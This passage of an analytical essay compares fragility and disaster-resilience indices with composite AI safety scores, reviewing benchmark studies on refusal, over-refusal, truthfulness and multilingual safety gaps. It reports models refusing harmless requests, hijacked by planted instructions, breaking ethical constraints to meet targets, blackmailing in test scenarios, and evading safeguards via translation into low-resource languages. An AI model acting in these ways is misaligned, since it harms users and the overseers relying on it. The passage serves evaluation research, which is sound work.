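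Ziaja shows how far such compensation could go using a Canadian index that averages six equally weighted attributes. A country that failed completely on the "security and crime" attribute but was perfect on the other five would still get 83% of the best possible score. On the Fragile States Index, the worst possible security score would add only 10 of a possible 120 points if nothing else went wrong. Neither case is realistic, since a collapse in security usually worsens other conditions too.

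Whether Malawi's rank was a mistake depends partly on how fragility is defined, which better data would not settle. ACLED defines it by whether a state can hold together and keep its authority, and by that definition Libya was plainly worse off. The Fund for Peace weighs a much wider range of social and economic pressures against a state's capacity to manage them, which makes the ranking at least arguable.

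Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. In Good Authority's *Is ranking failed or fragile states a futile business?* (2014), the political scientists Lionel Beehner and Joseph Young note that Iran became the "most improved" country partly because it had agreed to nuclear talks with the West. They doubt that this made the Iranian state any stronger, and they question what it means that South Sudan had overtaken Somalia as the most fragile state. Indicators can also be ambiguous. If few refugees leave North Korea, that could mean that people feel safe there or that the state is strong enough to stop them leaving. Only two of the nine indices that Ziaja compared came with measures of uncertainty, and the Fragile States Index was not one of them, so nobody could tell whether a small change in its scores was more than noise.

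### What the defenders say

The Fund for Peace describes its index as an entry point for deeper analysis and says that the main aim is to follow trends within each country. It also argues that it can check its three kinds of evidence against one another. This reasonably addresses worries about errors in a single source, but it doesn't justify the weights. The emphasis on trends is a weaker defence, because Beehner and Young find those trends hard to interpret.

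The Fund for Peace also publishes its indicator scores, so anyone can look up why a country got its total. Its *Fragile States Index 2023* (2023) gives the totals and rankings from page 6 but doesn't list the scores by indicator until page 60.

Beehner and Young criticise the index but also call it a worthy effort and a useful rule of thumb, since the countries it rates least fragile are generally safer and better run than those it rates most fragile. They add that rankings can change behaviour, citing research by Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons on how governments respond to international rankings on human trafficking. Ziaja agrees that all nine indices can separate the extremes but thinks this adds little to what an informed person would already have said. Countries in the middle of the list are harder to compare, since quite different countries have similar totals there.

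### Types instead of ranks

Ziaja later worked with Jörn Grävingholt and Merle Kreibaum on an alternative that does not rank countries. Their model, *Constellations of State Fragility* from the German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS), has three dimensions: authority (control of violence), capacity (provision of basic services) and legitimacy (the population's consent to the state's rule).

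Each dimension has three or four indicators on a scale from 0 to 1, and the dimension's score is the lowest of them. A country might score 1.0 on battle deaths, 0.5 on homicides and 0.2 on an expert rating of the state's monopoly on violence. Its authority score is then 0.2, whereas an average would give 0.57. The researchers use the lowest score because a low murder rate doesn't make up for a civil war.

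They then keep the three scores separate and look for groups of countries with similar combinations. The statistical method, finite mixture modelling, treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, estimates the centre of each cloud, and calculates how likely each country is to belong to each cloud. The first version covered 171 countries from 2005 to 2015 and produced six types.

| Type | Main weakness | Examples in 2015 |
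|---|---|---|
| Dysfunctional | All three dimensions | Central African Republic, Libya, Somalia |
| Low-authority | Control of violence | Guatemala, Jamaica, South Africa |
| Low-capacity | Basic services | Haiti, Togo, Zimbabwe |
| Low-legitimacy | Consent of the population | Belarus, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| Semi-functional | Middling on all three | Cape Verde, Panama, Peru |
| Well-functioning | None | Austria, Japan, Slovenia |

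Low-authority, low-legitimacy and semi-functional states had overlapping scores on the Fragile States Index over the same years. A donor who looked only at the total score could therefore confuse a country that needs help reducing violent crime with one whose government represses its critics. *Constellations of State Fragility* (Lorch, Ziaja and Grävingholt, 2024) argues that such confusion has contributed to the frequent failure of international engagement in fragile states.

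The researchers also had to choose the number of types. They considered four to ten, judging that fewer would give too little detail and more would be unmanageable. Ten fitted the data best, but they chose six, where the fit had a smaller peak, because six are easier to use. The current version has data up to 2024 and eight types. Taking the lowest indicator as a dimension's score also makes that score sensitive to measurement error, as with the worst-cell score. A type is still a summary, so a country can have a second weakness that its label doesn't show. IDOS publishes the dimension scores and the probability of each classification, which makes borderline cases easier to spot. Syria, for example, was a low-legitimacy state until 2010, a borderline case in 2011 and dysfunctional from 2012.

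### The OECD's move from one label to several dimensions

The OECD, whose reports guide many aid donors, used to sort countries into fragile and non-fragile. *States of Fragility 2015* (OECD, 2015) instead treated fragility as something that can affect any country, and assessed it on five dimensions: violence, justice, institutions, economic foundations and resilience. Green (2015), in *A new/better way of measuring the fragility of states?*, welcomed the change because it could show, for example, that Benin was vulnerable in economic foundations and resilience, and Cambodia in justice and institutions, vulnerabilities that would need different kinds of help.

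The change replaced a simple list of fragile states with a more complicated five-pointed diagram. Nine countries vulnerable on every dimension sat in the middle, and the rest were spread over various combinations of dimensions, of which 32 are possible. Green also saw a political drawback. If every state is fragile in its own way, it becomes harder to argue that some countries need special treatment. There was also no obvious place to stop adding dimensions, because readers suggested many more and wanted to drop few.

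The more detailed results also contained mistakes. In Good Authority's *The OECD's fragility index is surprisingly fragile and difficult to reproduce*, Thomas Scherer reported that the classifications did not match the data and that, by his count, only 30 of the 70 listed states were in the right place. The OECD replied that he had used different datasets and years, but admitted errors in the diagram. OECD's *Corrigendum* (2015) replaced the diagram. It also corrected a map of the "fragile states and economies" used in the report, removing Iran and Mozambique and adding Kosovo and the Gaza Strip. The report had therefore kept the old list alongside the five dimensions.

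According to OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025), the organisation added a sixth dimension in 2022 and has now moved away from the "fragile" label, which many consider politically insensitive. The framework now uses 56 indicators across economic, environmental, political, security, societal and human dimensions. OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) finds some degree of fragility in all 177 countries and territories, but focuses mainly on the 61 where it is extreme (18) or high (43). In effect, this brings back the short list, with two grades. That may be unavoidable, since donors have to set priorities and the 61 contain a quarter of the world's people and 72% of its extreme poor.

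Detailed profiles also need more data than many countries have. OECD's *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard* (2026) includes a country if data are available for at least 70% of the 56 indicators, and estimates the missing values from the 15 most similar countries. Up to 16 values in a profile could therefore be estimates. These will tend to make a country look like its peers, which makes its unusual weaknesses harder to find.

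*Lost in Aggregation* (Asylbek kyzy, Milante and colleagues, 2025) reviews the most widely used fragility indices and concludes that they contain useful signals, along with noise from poor sourcing, double-counting and old data. The team's earlier policy brief, *Measuring State Fragility* (2024), explains how the data get old. An expert may rate a country on the previous year's evidence, and another index may use that rating a year later, so the final score can rest on information that is three or four years old.

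The brief also lists the twenty most fragile countries in 2020 according to several sources. Three of these sources are ordinary rankings: the Fragile States Index, a German foundation's index of weak states and the World Bank's ratings of policies and institutions. Nine countries, including Somalia, Yemen and South Sudan, appear in all three top twenties, while 25 appear in only one. Some of the disagreement arises because the World Bank publishes its ratings for a limited set of countries.

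Asylbek kyzy and colleagues advise policymakers to decide what sort of state they want to build, then use the underlying indicators instead of the composites. This is good advice for a government studying its own country, but less practical for a donor comparing 177 countries on 56 indicators, who would have to read almost 10,000 numbers.

### Testing resilience indices against real disasters

Critics of fragility indices mostly rely on conceptual objections and on rankings that look wrong. Disaster indices allow a more direct test, because a county rated as resilient should suffer less from a storm of a given strength. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2016) tested five American indices this way, using records from ten southeastern states between 2000 and 2012. The records cover more than 67,000 cases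 of a disaster affecting a county, over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths.

They estimated how property losses varied with the index score, controlling for the strength of the event, the value of the county's buildings and equipment, and how often disasters occurred there. They ran similar analyses for deaths and for the number of federal disaster declarations in the county. A good resilience index should have a negative relationship with all three outcomes, and a good vulnerability index a positive one. A zero in the table means that the relationship was not statistically significant.

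| Index | Expected sign | Property losses | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC) | − | + (wrong) | 0 | + (wrong) |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI) | − | − | − | 0 |
| Resilience Capacity Index (RCI) | − | − | − | 0 |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | + | + | 0 | + |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI, a different index) | + | + | + (weak) | − (wrong, weak) |

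No index predicted all three outcomes. According to the abstract, two indices explain disaster declarations, but only SoVI had a significant result in the expected direction. Declarations are also the least reliable of the three measures, because politics affects them and a well-organised county might be better at obtaining one.

BRIC's failure to predict property losses is harder to explain away. Counties that scored one standard deviation higher on this widely cited index, which has 36 carefully chosen components, suffered about 9% more damage, other things being equal. Bakkensen and colleagues tried several other versions of the analysis, and none gave a significant result in the expected direction. BRIC has a correlation of 0.81 with CDRI in the counties that both cover, yet CDRI's association with losses was in the expected direction. The results for the two indices come from different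 sets of counties, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that agreement between two indices is poor evidence that either one works.

Even the successful results were modest. Each index, together with the control variables, explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in losses, and with thousands of observations a weak relationship can easily be statistically significant. CDRI and SoVI did best overall, perhaps partly because their developers had already compared them with real outcomes. Bakkensen and colleagues recommend that developers state which outcomes an index is meant to explain and publish separate scores for functions such as electricity, housing and transport. Others could then test each score separately.

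*A Comparative Analysis of Disaster Risk, Vulnerability and Resilience Composite Indicators* (Beccari, 2016) reviewed 106 methods published up to March 2015. Only 20 (19%) came with any sensitivity or uncertainty analysis. Only one of those analyses, which tested 54 ways of building the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI), was comprehensive. Developers had validated five of the methods in some way, three of them against disaster outcomes. Equal weighting was the most common choice, used in 44 methods.

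Many of these indices seem to use variables chosen for convenience. The most common were population density and unemployment, which statistical agencies already collect. Of the 106 methods, 31 had no variable about disaster hazards, impacts or preparations. Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. *Degree and direction of overlap between social vulnerability and community resilience measurements* (2022) describes validation as a current focus for vulnerability indices, but finds that resilience indicators are less developed.

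### How far the comparison with AI scores goes

Most objections to fragility indices apply to AI safety scores with little change. HELM Safety, for example, weights overlapping benchmarks equally and gives nearly equal totals to models with very different faults. An index that separates the extremes can help donors, who mostly want to find the countries in most trouble. This defence applies less well to AI safety scores because buyers usually choose among the best models, whose scores may be almost the same.

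AI testers have a large advantage because they can repeat a test whenever they like. A county may go decades without a major hurricane, and nobody can rerun Katrina with a better evacuation plan. Testers can give a model a thousand requests in English and then the same thousand in Swahili, changing nothing else. They can also make random error as small as their budget allows. For a model that passes 90% of items, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 independent items and 0.3 points with 10,000. Testers also observe the model's behaviour directly, whereas a disaster index relies on indirect measures of resilience, such as unemployment.

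However, repeating tests does not widen their coverage, and a bad reply in a test does not show that a person would be harmed. An AI counterpart to the study by Bakkensen and colleagues would compare models' scores with incidents in real use, adjusting for how many people use each model and what they use it for.

The other big difference is that AI scores are easier to raise without improving what they are meant to measure. A government that wants to lower its child mortality figure mostly has to stop children dying, unless it falsifies the data. A developer can train a model on a benchmark's published items, or on close imitations, and raise its pass rate without making it safer when users ask for something else. Governments do respond to rankings, but few county officials would try to change their population density to improve a resilience score. A disaster index that predicts losses today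 will therefore probably keep predicting them for a while. A link between an AI safety score and real-world harm could disappear once developers began training for the score, so researchers would have to recheck it for each generation of models, using items that the developers had not seen.

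## When one number is a fair summary

Critics fault the Fragile States Index for adding up unlike problems, but people add up unlike things all the time, often for good reasons. A household budget puts rent and groceries into one total, and a maths mark combines algebra with geometry. The case for a single AI safety score rests on four premises:

1. The components rise and fall together, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.
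2. Where they don't, there are weights that the people relying on the score can accept.
3. The components cover what the decision is about.
4. People decide better with one number than with a profile, meaning a separate result for each component.

A score can be fair without meeting all four premises. If every component ranked the models in the same order, any positive weights would produce that order too, so the weights would not need defending. If the components disagree, the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Coverage and usefulness to readers matter in both cases. The section on weights dealt with the second premise, and the next three sections test the third by examining which users, harms and perturbations a score covers. That leaves whether the components move together and what readers do with the result.

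The OECD handbook describes two camps among statisticians. Aggregators believe that a summary number can capture something real and that it attracts the media and therefore policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop once they had a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The handbook takes neither side. It judges a composite by its fitness for purpose and its acceptance by peers, and recommends using composites to start a discussion.

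Aggregators and non-aggregators are partly addressing different issues. Non-aggregators object mainly to the weights, which would matter little if the components agreed. Aggregators argue that a single number attracts media attention, but a number that gets into the newspapers can still lead to a bad choice.

### Item response theory and factor analysis

Exam designers also need to know whether a set of questions measures one thing. Many of them use item response theory, which explains a test result by the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In AI safety, the test-takers are language models, the questions are test items, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. "Ability" here means whatever unobserved trait makes safe replies more likely.

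The usual version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination sets how sharply that chance changes around this point. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a model one unit below passes 27% of the time. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models much better.

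Researchers estimate θ, a and b from a table of which models passed which items. A program searches for the values that make this table most probable. Unlike a plain pass rate, the resulting ability estimates account for item difficulty, so researchers can compare models tested on different items.

Researchers can test whether a single ability score is enough to describe each model by comparing it with a version that gives each model several scores and lets different items depend on different abilities. They hide some of the replies and see which version predicts them best. If a single ability explains the results, the extra scores should hardly improve the predictions.

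Factor analysis addresses the same question for whole benchmarks, using the correlations between them. If one latent factor (an unobserved trait) produces all the correlations, each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If no set of loadings closely reproduces the observed correlations, the analyst adds another factor.

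### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had scores for all eight. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The fit with three factors was acceptable by one common standard but not by another.

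| Factor | Benchmarks | What marks the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health requests) | A search for fixed phrases |

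Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Models that refuse dangerous requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Truthfulness and refusal strictness correlate at only 0.01, so knowing how strict a model is barely helps predict how truthful it is.

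An average of the eight benchmarks would favour strict models, because five reward refusing harmful requests and only one rewards answering harmless ones. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse ten percentage points more of both kinds of request, while its scores on TruthfulQA and Health-ORSC stay the same. The average rises by (5 × 10 − 10)/8 = 5 points, although the model may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

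The exact number of factors is uncertain. Some of the criteria favoured two instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust result. They also fitted the theory directly to individual items, which again ruled out a single ability.

The labels are more doubtful. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it is grouped under truthfulness. The three groups also match the scoring methods. Language models scored everything in one group, phrase searches scored everything in another, and other automatic measures scored the rest. Part of the separation may therefore come from the scoring methods rather than the tested models' behaviour. The evidence for a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is stronger, since language models scored all four benchmarks involved.

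### One benchmark, and still more than one trait

A composite could avoid this trade-off by measuring only how reliably models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues looked for such a trait in HELM Safety, where four of the five benchmarks contain harmful requests. Three of the four were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every item. The 81 models had average pass rates of 92% to 94% on these three, which were SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest.

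Saturation is partly good news, because it means most current models refuse blunt requests for dangerous help. But these tests are little help in telling which of two good models is safer, so the leaderboard's differences in refusal come mostly from HarmBench.

The researchers therefore concentrated on 398 HarmBench items. These were direct requests, contextual requests (which place the harmful request inside a longer scenario) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the replies, fitted several item response theory models to the rest and used each model to predict the hidden replies. They repeated this with five random splits.

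They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a prediction gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. Predicting the average pass rate of 67% every time would score about 0.63.

| Items | Abilities in the statistical model | Log-loss on hidden replies |
|---|---|---|
| All | One (best version) | 0.322 |
| All | Three: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
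| All | Seven: one for each type of harm | 0.255 |
| Without copyright | One | 0.293 |
| Without copyright | Two: direct, contextual | 0.278 |

A model with three abilities predicts better than a model with one in all five splits, so HarmBench does not measure a single trait. The one-ability model still achieves over four fifths of the three-ability model's improvement over the crude guess, although part of this gain comes from accounting for how difficult each item is.

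Copyright seems to be the main obstacle to summarising safety in one number. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785 with each other, but only at 0.45 and 0.60 with the ability for copyright. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, while refusing a dangerous request depends on its disposition to refuse.

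Without the copyright items, adding a second ability to the model still improved its predictions in every split, but by only 0.015, compared with 0.064 for the third-ability model on the full set. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from slightly different statistical models. Even so, a HarmBench score without the copyright items seems to come fairly close to measuring a single ability.

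The researchers also tested whether a model's developer affects its results once ability is held constant. If one trait explained all the results, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model of equal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. When the researchers matched models on a single overall ability, 13 items showed a difference between developers. When they matched models on separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item did. Combining the types of request had probably created some of the apparent differences. However, the narrower ability estimates are based on the same items being tested, so they may hide real differences.

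The sample is also limited to 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Models from one company share training methods, so their results are not independent. The marks come from two language models, and a stricter or looser pass mark could change the pattern. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but they object to treating the total as a measure of one attribute.

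### Where results agree and where they don't

Other research supports the idea that refusal of harmful requests is close to a single trait. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on 18 types of harm and found that models that refused one type generally refused the others. The largest factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation in the results as the second largest, as measured by their eigenvalues. This was well above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required to treat refusal as one dimension.

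The ratio on a second dataset was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Many of the 61 configurations are the same model with different randomness settings, so the sample is effectively smaller than 61.

*aiXamine* (2026) measures how much a model's results vary between categories within the same test. On its safety alignment tests, the standard deviation averaged 5.6 points, one of the lowest figures among its nine groups of tests. Even so, a model could be noticeably weaker in the one category a buyer is interested in than it is on average.

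A single score is a much worse summary when it combines refusal with other behaviours. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares an average of nine existing safety tests with a new test that generates fresh adversarial prompts. The rank correlation was −0.04, and models moved by an average of seven places between the two rankings. Among the nine, every test that measured refusal correlated positively with the new test, but the content-moderation tests correlated negatively and cancelled out the effect. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family, for instance, scored 98–99% on the new prompts but only about 42% on one of the moderation tests.

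Disagreement is also common among tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often instructions planted in an email or web page hijack the model. ODCV-Bench measures how often a model breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. Higher figures in the table are worse.

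| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the worst of the twelve models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. They got 0.10. InjecAgent added little to the comparison because its attacks failed every time against ten of the models. Within AgentDojo, however, models ranked similarly whether the task involved banking, travel, office work or the chat program Slack. The disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to reflect real differences between the behaviours rather than just noisy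 tests.

Twelve models are still few, and small samples can be badly misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between AgentHarm and a measure from R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. AgentHarm did agree with another test of harmful compliance, which measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Their correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge.

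An average of several refusal tests is a reasonable summary of refusal. If a composite score also includes truthfulness, helpfulness on harmless requests or resistance to hijacking, there is little evidence that its components measure a shared trait.

### Safety scores and general capability

One number appears to summarise capability considerably better than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into the weighted sum that captured the most variation between 26 chat models, and that sum explained 71% of the variance. The figure from the factor analysis of the eight safety benchmarks was 47%, though the methods differ, so the two are not strictly comparable.

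Safety results could also move together because they all reflect general capability, which is the wrong trait for a safety score to measure. A developer could then train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They calculated the rank correlation between capability and each of a range of safety benchmarks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

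| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
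| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Scores on tests of knowledge tended to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of what a model is inclined to do often did not. BBQ contains both kinds of test, so scores on its two halves can move in opposite directions as models improve. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability, and a test with a low correlation isn't necessarily a good one.

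These results cover models from 2024 or earlier, but later studies also found that capability is a poor guide to safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the most vulnerable models in that comparison.

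Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlation was 0.34 for jailbreak resistance and −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. The samples are too small to establish that either relationship changed.

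The ability to recognise danger followed capability much more closely. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Models with similar capability also differed in safety by developer, so a rising safety score does not necessarily result from rising capability. A composite that mixes tests of recognition and behaviour could still rise with each generation of models even if their behaviour stayed the same.

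### A score as a total

The best argument for a single safety score is that it doesn't have to measure a trait. It could instead add up the losses a model causes, whether or not they have a common source. A company's total costs are meaningful even if its rent and electricity bills don't rise and fall together. In the same way, a total of losses can be meaningful even if its components have low or negative correlations.

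Aiming to measure a single trait can even produce the wrong score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in two ways. When they scored each benchmark as its designers intended, the average correlation between the three was −0.18. It rose to 0.78 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing harmless requests raised the score. The reversed version is a much more coherent measure of strictness, but nobody choosing a chatbot would want to reward it for refusing harmless requests.

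Treating the score as a total puts the whole burden on the weights. In a company's accounts, prices convert rent and electricity into the same unit. A safety total needs a similar conversion, and pass rates don't supply it. The expected loss from a model is

Loss = Σ exposure × failure rate × severity

where exposure is how often a situation arises in use and severity is the harm from one failure. A weighted average of pass rates ranks models by this loss only if each weight is proportional to exposure times severity.

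Suppose a service receives 5,000 harmless requests a month that sound dangerous, and 100 real requests for help with fraud. Suppose also that one wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and helping with one fraud request does h units.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 12% |
| Fraud requests assisted | 20% | 4% |
| Average pass rate, equal weights | 89% | 92% |
| Monthly loss | 100 + 20h | 600 + 4h |

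Model D has the higher average, but it causes less harm than Model C only if helping a fraudster is more than 31.25 times as bad as refusing an innocent customer (h > 31.25). If it is only ten times as bad, C is the better choice. Using equal weights amounts to assuming that it is exactly 50 times as bad.

Exposure and severity also vary between buyers. A bank would see more fraud requests than a health helpline, and a wrong refusal could be far more serious for the helpline. Each could calculate a sensible total for its own service, but no single set of weights on a public leaderboard can suit both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise argue that any combined score involves a choice about how to value different outcomes, and ask evaluators to justify their weights.

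A total must also count every kind of loss that matters. R-Judge's main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats five of 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

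A total of unrelated or opposed losses also needs a longer test. When components share a trait, a few well-chosen items can stand in for the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 such items to estimate how models would rank on a full composite. The estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the full one for the reversed refusal composite, and 0.79 for the version that rewards answering harmless requests.

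### What readers do with a rating

Anyone who has a model's profile of scores and the weights can work out the total, so in principle nobody should decide worse with the profile than with the total. One number can therefore help only because people have limited time, attention or skill. HELM Safety's 81 models and five benchmarks, for example, give 405 results, and a buyer who needs a shortlist by the afternoon won't study them all.

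There is little evidence on whether the shortlist would be good. The OECD handbook says the public often seems to find composites easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but an easily understood number can still lead to a poor decision. The research on human trafficking rankings that Beehner and Young cite is about how governments react to being ranked, not how well readers choose.

There seem to be no direct studies of how buyers, officials or the public use AI safety ratings. In a simple experiment, researchers could ask procurement staff what they need from a model, give half of them a single score and the other half a profile of the same results, and compare how well each group's choices met those needs.

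The closest available study, *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), shows what a buyer could see but did not observe any buyers. It compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for possible use in Norwegian public services. The researchers used 36 scenarios covering health care, public administration, language and safety, and ran each test ten times. A judge model rated each conversation on a five-step scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 100.

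Borealis had a higher overall score than Gemma at all four model sizes. It led by 0.8 points at the smallest size, which was within the variation between runs, and by 6 to 14 points at the others. In the language scenarios, however, its rate of critical failures, the most severe rating, was 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's at three of the four sizes. An agency worried mainly about those scenarios might reasonably prefer Gemma.

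The ranking also doesn't show whether either model is good enough. The largest Borealis model beat its Gemma counterpart by 6 points but scored only 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15% of cases. An official who saw only that Borealis came first could easily approve a model that the full results would have ruled out.

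## Which users a score covers

An official choosing a chatbot for Norwegian public services needs to know more than how well it handles Norwegian. Some of the people who write to it will be ill or in debt, and bad advice could hurt them badly. Others will never use it but will appear in the letters and decisions that it helps to draft. And before a test can produce any result, somebody has to decide which replies count as safe. The phrase "user group" runs these four kinds of people together, and a test can cover one kind thoroughly while missing the rest:

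- Writers are people who use a given language or dialect. MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, puts the same 315 requests to a model in ten languages, but neither the model nor the judge knows anything else about the person asking.
- Users at risk are people whose circumstances make a reply dangerous to them. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated 30 kinds of vulnerable user. These differ in their condition and in what they want from the chatbot, but not in language.
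- Subjects are people whom the output describes or decides about. HELM Safety's BBQ benchmark tests for stereotypes about the people in its questions, whoever is asking.
- Raters are people whose judgement defines "safe". Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, compared how people of different ethnicities and genders rated the same images, but not how image generators treat people who write in different languages.

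One person can have several of these roles. A depressed teenager who writes in Urdu is both a writer and a user at risk, and separate tests of Urdu and of depression may not show how the two combine.

### Languages and dialects

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that this raised the share of requests that got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The best models have since closed most of that gap, but many others have not.

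Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, ran MultiJail on 13 models. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of requests in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. This 2.3-point gap is small, but it comes entirely from three models: Llama 3.1 8B (17.4 points), EXAONE 3.5 (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8). The other ten were on average about 0.2 points safer in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8.

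The choice of languages matters as much as the choice of models. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations of 100 harmful requests into seven African languages. They made a second set by moving the requests to African settings. For example, a request about cheating in online exams became one about cheating in Uganda's national exams. The table shows the percentage of requests each model fulfilled.

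| Model | Original, English | Original, Swahili | Original, Yoruba | African setting, English | African setting, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 58 | 17 | 56 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 12 | 29 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 look equally safe in English, but in Yoruba, Haiku fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests and Opus fulfilled 7%. With 100 requests per language, Opus's increase from 2% in English could be chance, but Haiku's is too large for that. A benchmark with Swahili as its only African language would have missed most of Haiku's problem.

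Adapting the requests to African settings raised Opus's rate from 2% to 11% even in English. An English-speaking Nigerian may therefore get less protection than an English-only score suggests. But the adapted requests contain more detail than the originals, so the setting may not explain the whole increase.

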